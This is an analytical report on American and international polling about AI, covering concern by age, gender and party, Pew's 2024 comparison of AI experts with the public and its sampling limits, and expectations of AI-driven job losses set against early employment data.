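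The number is much lower when voters are asked about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said that AI is likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter may rank prices and health care first and still care about AI. Still, the answers suggest that many people hold this belief without letting it affect their politics much.

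### Who is most worried

Pew's flat national line hides large changes within age groups. The table gives the share in each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew's margin of error for under-30s is above 4 points, so single-year changes deserve some caution, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is well beyond chance. Gallup found the same trend among adults under 30 with a different panel and question. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Excitement also fell sharply in Gallup's separate poll of Generation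 Z.

It is less clear whether young adults are now the most worried group. People over 64 are still slightly more concerned on Pew's yearly question. When asked about AI's effect on society, 48% of under-30s expect harm, compared with 35% of people over 64, but 21% of the older group are unsure, compared with 8% of the younger group. Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap from 13 points to about 8. Quinnipiac University found little difference between generations. In its poll, 55% of Generation Z expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and the other generations ranged from 48% to 58%.

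Young adults seem to have lost the relative optimism about AI they had a few years ago, probably partly because they increasingly fear job losses. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that they have also become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health.

In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 63% of younger men viewed AI favorably, the highest share of any group. This appears to conflict with the findings above, but Navigator counts men up to 54 as younger, so its figure is weak evidence about people in their twenties.

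The difference between men and women is more consistent across polls. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Men were almost evenly split on how AI would affect them personally (29% positive, 27% negative), while women were more often negative (17% positive, 33% negative). In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

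Women still expect more harm from AI than men do, even though the gap in chatbot use shrank from 11 points to 3 between 2024 and 2026, so lack of experience does not fully explain their view. Women do use chatbots less often, with 20% using them daily compared with 27% of men, and fewer women say chatbots make them more productive. These differences could be a cause or a result of their doubts.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel this way, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025, the parties were nearly even, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, the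 shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. The national share was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so concern must have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans, by roughly 10 points each.

The change of president in January 2025 may have contributed. Republicans may view AI more favorably because their own administration supports it, and Democrats may distrust it for the same reason. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the polls can't prove it.

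The gap between the parties is larger when pollsters ask about strong concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, say AI is developing too quickly.

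### How people can use AI and worry about it

Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, and nearly half expect AI to harm society, so at least 14% must do both. Navigator found that, among adults of all ages, 35% of those with an unfavorable view of AI use it.

Americans can use chatbots and still think AI is bad for the country, because a person who stops using them loses the help with work but does little to prevent the wider harms they fear. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users find they help productivity. In the same survey, 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

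People also use AI without trusting it much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, while 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Users who doubt an answer can check it, or they can ask only questions where a mistake would do little harm. People also have little choice about seeing some AI output, because search engines place AI summaries above their results. Pew found that 60% of adults read these summaries, while 49% use chatbots.

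Americans who are more familiar with AI seem more hopeful about it, but they still worry. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of people who said they know a great deal about AI were excited about it and 50% were very concerned, compared with 12% and 31% of those who said they know hardly anything. Pew similarly found that people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than those who have heard a little to expect a positive effect on society (20% against 13%), but almost as likely to expect a negative one (39% against 41%).

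## Pew's survey of AI experts and the public

People who work on AI are far more hopeful about it than Americans in general. In Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys, 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The meaning of that gap depends a good deal on who the experts were.

### How Pew found its experts

Pew Research Center compiled its own list of AI experts in the United States because none existed. According to its methodology, Pew took the names of authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some of the conferences were academic, including NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing. Others were business events, such as the AI and Big Data Expo North America and the AI in Finance Summit New York. A few focused on policy, such as the Summit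 on AI and Democracy.

Pew excluded people who lived abroad, leaving 8,377 names, and found email addresses for 7,933 of them. It sent the first 600 invitations in mid-August 2024 and received very few responses. Pew then waited for the academic year to start, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on a random half of 400 people. After the test, it offered the card to everyone and began the main round of invitations on 3 October. By the end of that month, 1,013 people had completed the survey, or 12.8% of those with an email address. Most of them must have answered in October, roughly two months after the public did.

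The experts had to live in the US and confirm that their work or research related in any way to AI. This definition is broad enough to include a doctoral student with one co-written paper or a sales executive who gave a talk at an expo.

Pew Research Center reports that 66% of the experts who responded worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. For the big research conferences, Pew could list every author of every published paper, while for events without published papers it used the list of speakers. Students made up 40% of respondents, and 40% were under 30, presumably with much overlap. Only 10% had worked on AI for 20 years or more. A typical respondent was a young university researcher, though readers may picture employees of OpenAI or Google when journalists describe the result as a gap between the people who build AI and everyone else.

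The public sample was 5,410 members of Pew's probability panel, who answered in August 2024. Their cumulative response rate of 3% was lower than the experts'. The public results are still much easier to generalize, because Pew could weight them but not the experts' answers.

Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the full group of 1,013 experts. This figure is not very useful because it is calculated as if the experts were a random sample from a larger group. Pew wrote to everyone whose address it could find, so the main uncertainty comes from who chose to reply.

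Pew also split each sample in two and asked each half about five of ten fields, so the 73% and 23% for how people do their jobs come from only 484 experts and 2,709 adults. This raises the margin of error on the public's 23% from 1.6 points to about 2.3. The same kind of calculation gives about 4 points for the experts' 73%. Both margins are small compared with the 50-point gap.

Raymond Perrault, who co-chairs the AI Index's steering committee, was one of Pew's three outside advisers. The advisers commented on the sample design, the questionnaire and a draft of the report, and Pew took sole responsibility for the results. This arrangement was not improper, but it gave one of the Index's leaders a small part in the survey behind the Index's most quoted opinion figure.

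### Results by field

For each field, respondents could choose very or somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat or very negative, or not sure. The table combines the two positive answers into one share and the two negative answers into another. Some of the negative shares may be off by a point because of rounding.

| AI's effect over 20 years on | Experts: positive | Public: positive | Gap in points | Experts: negative | Public: negative | Public: not sure |
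| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 | 9% | 36% | 13% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 | 9% | 31% | 22% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| K-12 education | 61% | 24% | 37 | 20% | 34% | 19% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 | 28% | 39% | 16% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% | 16 | 38% | 25% | 30% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 | 43% | 47% | 24% |
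| The criminal justice system | 32% | 19% | 13 | 31% | 32% | 28% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 | 56% | 51% | 16% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 | 61% | 50% | 23% |

More of the experts expected harm than benefit in four of the ten fields, and in three (elections, news and the environment) they were more likely than the public to expect harm. The negative answers, which the Index doesn't chart, are a better test of Stanford's deleted claim about elections and personal relationships. They support it well for elections but less firmly for relationships, because fewer than half of either group expected harm there.

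In some fields, the gap in positive answers is a poor guide to how much experts and the public disagree. On the environment, experts were 16 points more likely to expect benefits, but also 13 points more likely to expect harm, because few of them were unsure. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gives −2 for the experts and −5 for the public, so on balance they hardly differ. On how people do their jobs, the same subtraction gives +64 for the experts and −13 for the public. That is a difference of 77 points, so the widely cited 50-point gap in positive answers if anything understates the disagreement.

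Pew found that 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make humans more productive over the next 20 years. This 57-point gap was the survey's widest in expectations, though the Index doesn't chart the question. Another 25% of the public chose "somewhat likely", and 45% thought it unlikely. So the public's low score on jobs can't come only from people who fear layoffs, since many Americans in 2024 doubted that AI would help anyone get more done. Some have probably changed their minds since, given how many chatbot users told Pew in 2026 that the tools help their own productivity.

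The two groups were closer on happiness. Only 22% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people happier. For "major harm to humans", the shares were 20% of experts and 35% of the public.

Experts also rated the AI of 2024 more highly than the public did. About half of experts (51%) said it would do better than a professional at driving a passenger, compared with 19% of the public. The figures were 41% and 19% for deciding who gets a loan, and 41% and 26% for medical diagnosis. Few people in either group thought AI would write better songs than songwriters. These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they concern the systems of two years ago.

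### How much the "not sure" answers matter

The public was much more likely than experts to be unsure. Dropping the unsure answers raises the positive share on how people do their jobs from 23% to 26% for the public and from 73% to 74% for experts, so the gap shrinks only from 50 points to 47. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 33 on medical care and from 16 to 9 on the environment.

Excluding unsure respondents assumes that they would have split the way everyone else did, and they may not have. On jobs, though, even if every unsure adult had answered positively and the experts' answers had stayed the same, the public figure would have been 36%, still only about half the experts' level.

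Uncertainty matters much more in questions about people's own lives. When Pew asked whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit, while a third of the public couldn't say. Among those who gave a definite answer, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit. The gap is still wide, but saying that "only a quarter of Americans think AI will benefit them" leaves out the third who were unsure.

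### Where experts and the public agree

The two groups gave similar answers to many questions about risk and oversight.

| Answer in 2024 | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
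| More concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| More concerned that the government will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Stanford HAI left most of this out of its April highlight, which was that experts and the public disagree on nearly everything about AI's future. Twice as many experts worried about too little regulation as about too much, but a reader who saw only the chart of ten fields might assume that experts want the government to leave AI alone.

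Pew asked which of two regulatory failures worried people more, so the question doesn't measure support for any particular law, and someone can fear weak regulation without wanting much of it. Majorities of both groups also doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, so many respondents seem to want effective regulation but not expect it. One university researcher told Pew in a follow-up interview that members of Congress at AI hearings "don't understand it at all". Pew's text also reverses the "not sure" shares on regulation, which its detailed results give as 21% for the public and 16% for the experts.

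Similar shares of experts and the public wanted more control over AI, but the two groups differed in their other answers. Among experts, 38% were comfortable with the amount of control they had and 4% were unsure. Among the public, 19% were comfortable and 26% were unsure.

The public and experts agreed less on some other worries. Both groups were very worried about AI being used to impersonate people, but the public more so (about 78%, against 65% of experts). Among the public, 57% were highly concerned that AI would leave people less connected to each other, compared with 37% of experts. The gap on job losses was even wider. The shared concerns are mostly about misuse and error.

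### Could the choice of experts explain the gap?

About seven in eight of the people Pew emailed did not complete the survey. AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, in which case 73% is too high. A simple calculation gives how strong this effect would have to be to explain the whole gap.

Suppose that the people on Pew's list were, taken together, no more positive about jobs than the public, at 23%. The 12.8% who responded were 73% positive. The positive share among the other 87.2% would then have to be:

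(23 − 0.128 × 73) / 0.872 ≈ 16%

For non-response to explain the whole gap, AI researchers who ignored the email would have to be gloomier about AI and work than the average American. There is no obvious reason they would be, so non-response almost certainly explains only part of the gap at most.

Non-response could still explain part of the gap. If half of the non-respondents were positive, about 53% of the full list would be positive, and the gap would be 30 points instead of 50. Neither the true figure nor the direction of any bias is known, because the revised invitation stressed the topic's importance and may have attracted worried experts as well as enthusiastic ones. The calculation also covers only people on Pew's list, which could not include engineers at AI companies who never publish or speak at conferences.

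The experts were also mostly men (74%, with 21% women), unlike the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States as a whole. Overall, 56% of experts expected this, compared with 17% of the public. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would fall to about 50%, so the shortage of women accounts for around 6 points of the 39-point gap.

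An equal mix of men and women among the experts would be useful only for a fairer comparison with the public, which is about half female. It wouldn't necessarily represent AI experts more accurately, because the field may be mostly male.

Much of what people call the expert view is the view of male experts, who were 41 points more positive than men in general (63% against 22%). Female experts were 24 points more positive than women in general (36% against 12%). The sample included only a little over 200 female experts, so chance could move their figure by about 6 points, but that is too little to explain the difference between the two gaps. Female experts were also less positive than male experts about AI in schools (42% against 68%) and medical care (72% against 89%).

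Race, like gender, may explain part of the gap between the experts and the public. Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian Americans are more positive about AI than other Americans. Among English-speaking Asian adults in the public survey, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, the highest share of any group by sex, age or race in Pew's tables but still 25 points below the experts. Combinations of traits could matter more than any one of them, since a young Asian man with a doctorate may well be more positive than the average young person, Asian American or man. Testing this would require comparing the experts with similar members of the public, which Pew's published tables don't allow.

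The two groups may also have had different technologies in mind. Pew asked the experts how often they thought Americans interact with AI, and 79% said several times a day or more. Only 27% of adults said they interact with it that often. The experts were presumably counting tools such as social media feeds and navigation apps, which many people don't think of as AI. If so, part of the gap may come from experts predicting the effects of a broader set of tools.

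After each of these checks, a large gap remains between the public and the experts on how AI will affect jobs and the country as a whole. The size of the gap between the public and AI experts in general is still uncertain, and it could easily be 10 or 20 points smaller than the headline figure.

### University and company experts

Experts at private companies were only a little more positive than those at universities about AI's effect on the country, with 63% and 55% respectively expecting good results. Excluding the company employees would therefore barely change the comparison with the public. The small gap also suggests that financial interest isn't the main source of the experts' optimism. It doesn't rule out self-interest, since university researchers can have financial interests in AI too, through grants or future jobs.

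University and company experts differed more on trust in companies than on trust in the government. According to Pew Research Center, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. The public's figure was 59%, almost the same as that of university experts. On trust in the government, the figures were 56% for university experts and 48% for company experts.

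Among university experts, 55% were positive about AI's effect on the country and 60% had little confidence in the companies, so at least 15% must have been positive about AI without believing that its makers are responsible. Nearly four in ten company employees also doubted their own industry.

### Which figures belong together

The April coverage paired the 10% of Americans who were "more excited" with the 56% of experts who were "positive", but the two figures come from different questions asked in different years. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) shows that the 10% comes from a June 2025 survey, conducted about eight months after the experts answered.

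Pew asked both groups both questions in 2024, so experts and the public can be compared on each one. 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, a gap of 36 points. The gap was 39 points on AI's effect on the country. Comparing experts' answer to one question with the public's answer to the other gives a gap of 46 points.

The 2024 figures also keep appearing beside newer ones. In a story on Pew's 2026 research, The Next Web (2026) gave the 73% and 23% figures immediately after the share of workers who "now" use AI in their jobs. Readers could easily mistake the comparison for a new result.

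### What has changed since 2024

Pew doesn't appear to have surveyed AI experts again, so their answers come from before two years of very fast progress in AI.

Public opinion has changed little on the broadest questions. Between 2024 and Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, the share expecting AI to have a positive effect fell by one point and the share expecting a negative one rose by five. The newer question asked about "society" instead of "the U.S.", which may explain part of that rise. The share more excited than concerned has barely moved. If the experts had not changed their views, these changes would have widened the two gaps by only a point or two, but the experts' views may have shifted by much more than that, in either direction.

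Healthcare is the field with the most new evidence and the one where the public was most optimistic in 2024. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would affect patients' health. Yam and colleagues report that 37% expected better health, 36% expected worse and 26% expected little difference.

The 2024 and 2026 surveys asked different questions, so this result does not show a fall from the 44% who were positive about medical care in 2024. The earlier question covered medical care as a whole over 20 years, and it let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", which 38% of them did. The newer one asked only about patients' health, and nearly everyone chose one of its three answers. Pew had also asked that question in 2022, and the national result has hardly changed since. The 2026 survey does suggest that the public's optimism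 about AI was fairly shallow even in medicine, the field where it was highest, because people divide evenly when asked whether patients will get healthier.

The national figure held steady while younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 expecting worse health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while the share of people aged 65 and older expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%. The differences by income are even larger. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better health and 26% expected worse, compared with 25% and 41% of lower-income adults. Even the upper-income group is well below the 84% of experts who were positive about medical care, though the questions differ.

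People's views also depend on what AI would do and whether a person would check its work. About 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, but only 26% were happy for it to do so without human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to have no part and 5% would let it decide without review. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable.

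Some of the expected harm has little to do with medical accuracy. In the same survey, Yam and colleagues found that 47% thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% thought it would improve it. About half also expected AI to make health information less secure. People were more hopeful about access to care, which about three in ten expected to improve. A researcher who answers "positive" on medical care and a patient who answers "negative" could both turn out to be right, since the researcher may be thinking of better diagnoses or new drugs and the patient of a doctor who spends the appointment looking at a screen.

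The wish for more control that experts and the public shared in 2024 also appears in healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults think it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them when AI is used in their care. Gleeson (2026) covers a related Pew result in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare, under the headline *53% of US adults feel they have no say*. The headline slightly overstates the result, since the 53% includes people who said they had "not too much" control over AI in their healthcare as well as those who said they had none.

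## Expectations about job losses

Pollsters ask three main questions about AI and work: how AI will affect the way people work, how it will affect the number of jobs in the country, and whether it threatens the respondent's own job. An accountant could expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country and still feel sure of keeping her own, so answers to one question don't reliably predict answers to the others.

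| Question | Survey | Who answered | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI have a positive effect on how people do their jobs? | Pew, 2024 | US adults and AI experts | 20 years | Positive: 23% of the public, 73% of experts |
| Will AI change how you do your current job? | Ipsos, 2025 | People in 30 countries | 5 years | Very likely 22%, not likely 32% |
| Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the US? | Pew, 2024 | US adults and AI experts | 20 years | Fewer: 64% of the public, 39% of experts |
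| The same question | Pew, June 2026 | US adults | 20 years | Fewer: 71% |
| Will AI replace your current job? | Ipsos, 2025 | People in 30 countries | 5 years | Very likely 11%, not likely 56% |

### The number of jobs

When Pew asks about the number of jobs, people can answer "more jobs", "fewer jobs", "will not make much difference" or "not sure". Pew switches the order of the first two so that the order doesn't favor either one. The table combines the 2024 results from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* with newer ones from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

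| AI will lead to | Experts, 2024 | Public, 2024 | Public, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 71% |
| Not much difference | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| More jobs | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | 10% | 16% | 14% |

In 2024, about 13 Americans expected fewer jobs for every one who expected more. Among the experts, the ratio was about two to one. Leaving out unsure respondents widens the gap between the two groups from 25 points to 34, with 77% of the public and 43% of experts expecting fewer jobs. On several of Pew's other questions, leaving them out narrows the gap.

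The 64% is the share of people who expect a decline in jobs. Pew didn't ask how large a decline they expect, so someone who expects employment to end up 1% lower gives the same answer as someone who expects half of all jobs to disappear.

The groups were even further apart on how much the prospect worried them. Pew Research Center found that 56% of the public and 25% of experts were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss. Since 39% of experts expected fewer jobs, at least 14% expected this without being highly concerned. They may think that the decline will be slow, or that people who lose their jobs will find others. AI specialists may also feel that their own jobs are fairly safe.

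"Job loss" also differs slightly in meaning from "fewer jobs." If AI eliminates a million jobs and creates a million new ones, the total stays the same, but a million people have lost their jobs. Someone who expects this could be very concerned about job loss and still tell Pew that AI won't make much difference to the number of jobs.

### How experts can be positive about work and still expect losses

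Among experts, 73% were positive about AI's effect on how people do their jobs, even though twice as many expected fewer jobs as expected more. Part of the explanation is that most experts did not expect fewer jobs. About 61% expected more jobs, expected little change or weren't sure, and they could make up most of the 73%.

Among experts, 73% were positive about AI's effect on how people do their jobs and 39% expected fewer jobs, so at least 12% must have held both views. This figure is approximate because Pew asked only half of the experts about how people do their jobs.

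These two views are consistent because both can follow from higher productivity, which most of the experts expected. The number of workers an industry needs is roughly the amount of work its customers want divided by the amount each worker can do. Suppose AI lets each accountant handle 25% more clients. If the number of clients stays the same, the industry needs 20% fewer accountants (1 / 1.25 = 0.8). If lower prices attract 25% more clients, it needs as many accountants as before, and if they attract more than that, it needs more accountants. In all three cases, an expert could reasonably say that AI has a positive effect on how accountants do their jobs.

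In follow-up interviews with Pew Research Center, one expert, a software engineer, was excited about automating more coding despite seeing the technology as "in competition with my job". Another was much gloomier, and guessed that AI would create perhaps 10 jobs for every 1,000 it took away.

The public's answers are easier to reconcile. In 2024, few Americans expected AI to make people much more productive, and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Many may have been thinking of companies replacing people with machines that are cheaper but no better at the work.

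### Which occupations people expect to shrink

Pew also asked about ten occupations, on which experts and the public often agreed. The figures are the shares who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in each occupation over 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and NBC Miami reported several of them, and the rest come from Pew and Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter. Stanford originally switched some of the values, which are corrected here.

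| Occupation | Public | Experts | Public minus experts, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% | +7 |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% | −2 |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% | +10 |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% | +12 |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% | −29 |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% | +2 |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% | +10 |
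| Lawyers | 23% | 38% | −15 |

Truck driving has by far the largest gap. Jeff Gottfried of Pew told NBC Miami that the experts see trucking as ripe for disruption because driverless technology is improving. The experts also rated the driving ability of 2024's AI much more highly than the public did. Some of the gap comes from the 21% of the public who weren't sure about truck drivers.

The experts' greater pessimism about lawyers may have a similar cause. Much legal work is reading and drafting documents, which language models do well, and AI researchers were probably more aware of this in 2024 than most people. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among teachers and doctors. The experts were very positive about AI in medical care, and perhaps they imagined it helping doctors while other people imagined it replacing them.

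In the corrected figures, the public was more pessimistic than the experts about job losses in five of the ten occupations, and the experts were more pessimistic in four. The averages for all ten are almost the same, at 44.8% for the public and 45.4% for the experts. This doesn't really support the conclusion in Stanford HAI's April chapter that the public is generally more likely to expect job losses across occupations.

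Including unsure respondents makes the public look a little less pessimistic than it was. Between 13% and 26% of the public weren't sure, depending on the occupation, and leaving them out would raise the public's average to between 51% and 61%. The gap with the experts would then be at most about 15 points, compared with 34 points on the total number of jobs among people with a definite answer.

The experts and the public therefore disagreed much more about the total than about these ten occupations. This may be because experts were more likely to expect new jobs elsewhere to make up for the losses, or because the two groups disagreed about occupations that Pew left off its list, such as office clerks or salespeople. The ten occupations also differ greatly in size, and a simple average gives musicians the same weight as cashiers.

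### How expectations have changed since 2024

Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. Sampling error on the difference between the two surveys is about 2.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while fewer people said that AI wouldn't make much difference or that they weren't sure.

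Over the same period, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed. The jobs question may be better for detecting recent shifts in opinion, since people who were already mostly concerned in 2024 could still come to expect job losses.

In a July poll by the survey company Verasight, 72% of 1,690 US adults expected fewer job opportunities, close to Pew's 71% (*AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, 2026). The two polls worded the question differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in Pew's figure less likely.

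McClain and Park report the increase by age.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and older | 58% | 63% | +5 |

Adults under 30 used to be less pessimistic about jobs than middle-aged people, but are now about equally pessimistic. The 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 could be due to chance. People over 64 are the least likely to expect job losses, perhaps because more of them are unsure. More of them are also unsure about AI's effect on society.

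Gadget Review's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a 14-point party gap in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans. That is twice as wide as the party gap Pew found in June on concern about AI in general. McClain and Park don't give their jobs results by party.

The article also reports that public anxiety about AI rose from 68% to 73%. The 73% almost certainly comes from a different question than the party figures, because if 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans are concerned, nearly every independent would have to be concerned for the total to reach 73%. Quoting the 73% and the party figures as parts of one result would be a mistake.

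College graduates were the most worried about their jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, though half of them regularly use AI. Gadget Review suggests that people fear AI more as they come to understand it. But graduates are also more likely to have office jobs, where chatbots can help more than they can in work like roofing, so their worry may come more from the kind of work they do than from what they know about AI.

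### Expectations in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, but most of the world leans the same way. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 37 countries. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic country, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). This may be the same 71% that Pew published in August, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

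*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. Possible reasons include a larger share of office work in rich countries and faster job growth in some poorer ones.

Income can't be the whole explanation, though. Stanford HAI describes a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, which asked whether AI was more likely to create new jobs or eliminate existing ones. More than 60% of respondents in India, Mexico and Nigeria expected it to create more jobs than it eliminates, but so did more than 60% in the rich countries of Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Canada and the United States were the most pessimistic, with 68% and 67% expecting AI to eliminate jobs.

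The American results also show how much optimism depends on the answers offered. The Ipsos and Google question seems to have had only two. If so, about 33% of Americans chose job creation. In Pew's 2026 survey, 5% expected more jobs, and another 24% said that AI wouldn't make much difference or that they weren't sure. The total, 29%, is close to 33%. When people without a strong view have to choose between two answers, most apparently choose job creation, and the pessimistic share hardly changes.

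### Whether people fear for their own jobs

Far fewer people expect AI to take their own job. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 11% thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and 56% thought it not likely. Both shares were the same as in 2024.

About a quarter of respondents said AI was "somewhat likely" to replace them in their job, bringing the share who thought it at least somewhat likely to 37%. A larger share, 61%, thought AI was at least somewhat likely to change how they do their job. At least 24% therefore expected AI to change their job without replacing them.

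Ipsos's 11% and Pew's 71% are hard to compare because Ipsos asked people in 30 countries about the next five years, while Pew asked Americans about the next 20. Many people might consider their job safe until 2030 but not know whether it will be safe in 2045. The gap between the two figures is therefore weak evidence that people expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own.

The answers would also be compatible if everything else were the same. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who predicted they would keep theirs. By that standard, 11% isn't a low number, because replacing 11% of workers within five years would be a severe shock to the labor market.

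Another pair of Ipsos questions provides better evidence for the contrast. Ipsos asked the same people whether AI would make their own job and the job market better or worse over the next five years. According to Stanford HAI, respondents in North America and Europe were more positive about their own jobs than about the job market. Even so, only 33% of Americans thought AI would make their own job better, compared with 40% worldwide.

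Some people may be too confident about their own jobs, since it is easier to picture a machine doing a stranger's work than one's own. Others probably know things about their jobs that an outsider would miss, such as how much of the day they spend calming angry customers. These surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

One American poll appears to contradict Ipsos. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 70% of registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace their jobs, including 36% who were very concerned. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 voters in early June. However, the article's chart is titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", which suggests that the question may have been about workers in general. If so, 70% is unsurprising, since it is close to Pew's 71%. Even if voters did answer about their own jobs, they could be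 somewhat concerned about losing them without thinking it likely.

### What has happened to employment so far

Economists have begun to look for the job losses people expect. Their studies usually compare occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. Exposed workers won't necessarily lose their jobs, since AI may make them more productive and raise demand for their work.

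The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative and can partly come from growth in other groups, so it doesn't mean that AI put 19% of these young workers out of a job. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and evidence from other countries also gives little support for a general fall in employment.

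The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) similarly reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

Hiring can drop well before headcount does. A company with 1,000 employees might lose and replace 100 of them each year. If it hires 20% fewer people, it still has 980 employees a year later, a decline of only 2%. An economist could easily miss that decline, but a graduate looking for a first job would find 20% fewer openings.

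The Canadian evidence is a reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), on the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a generally weaker job market. Such a slowdown could affect young people more, because employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss staff. A slowdown would explain less of the French and American results, where young people did worse in exposed occupations than in others, unless the exposed occupations were also more sensitive to it.

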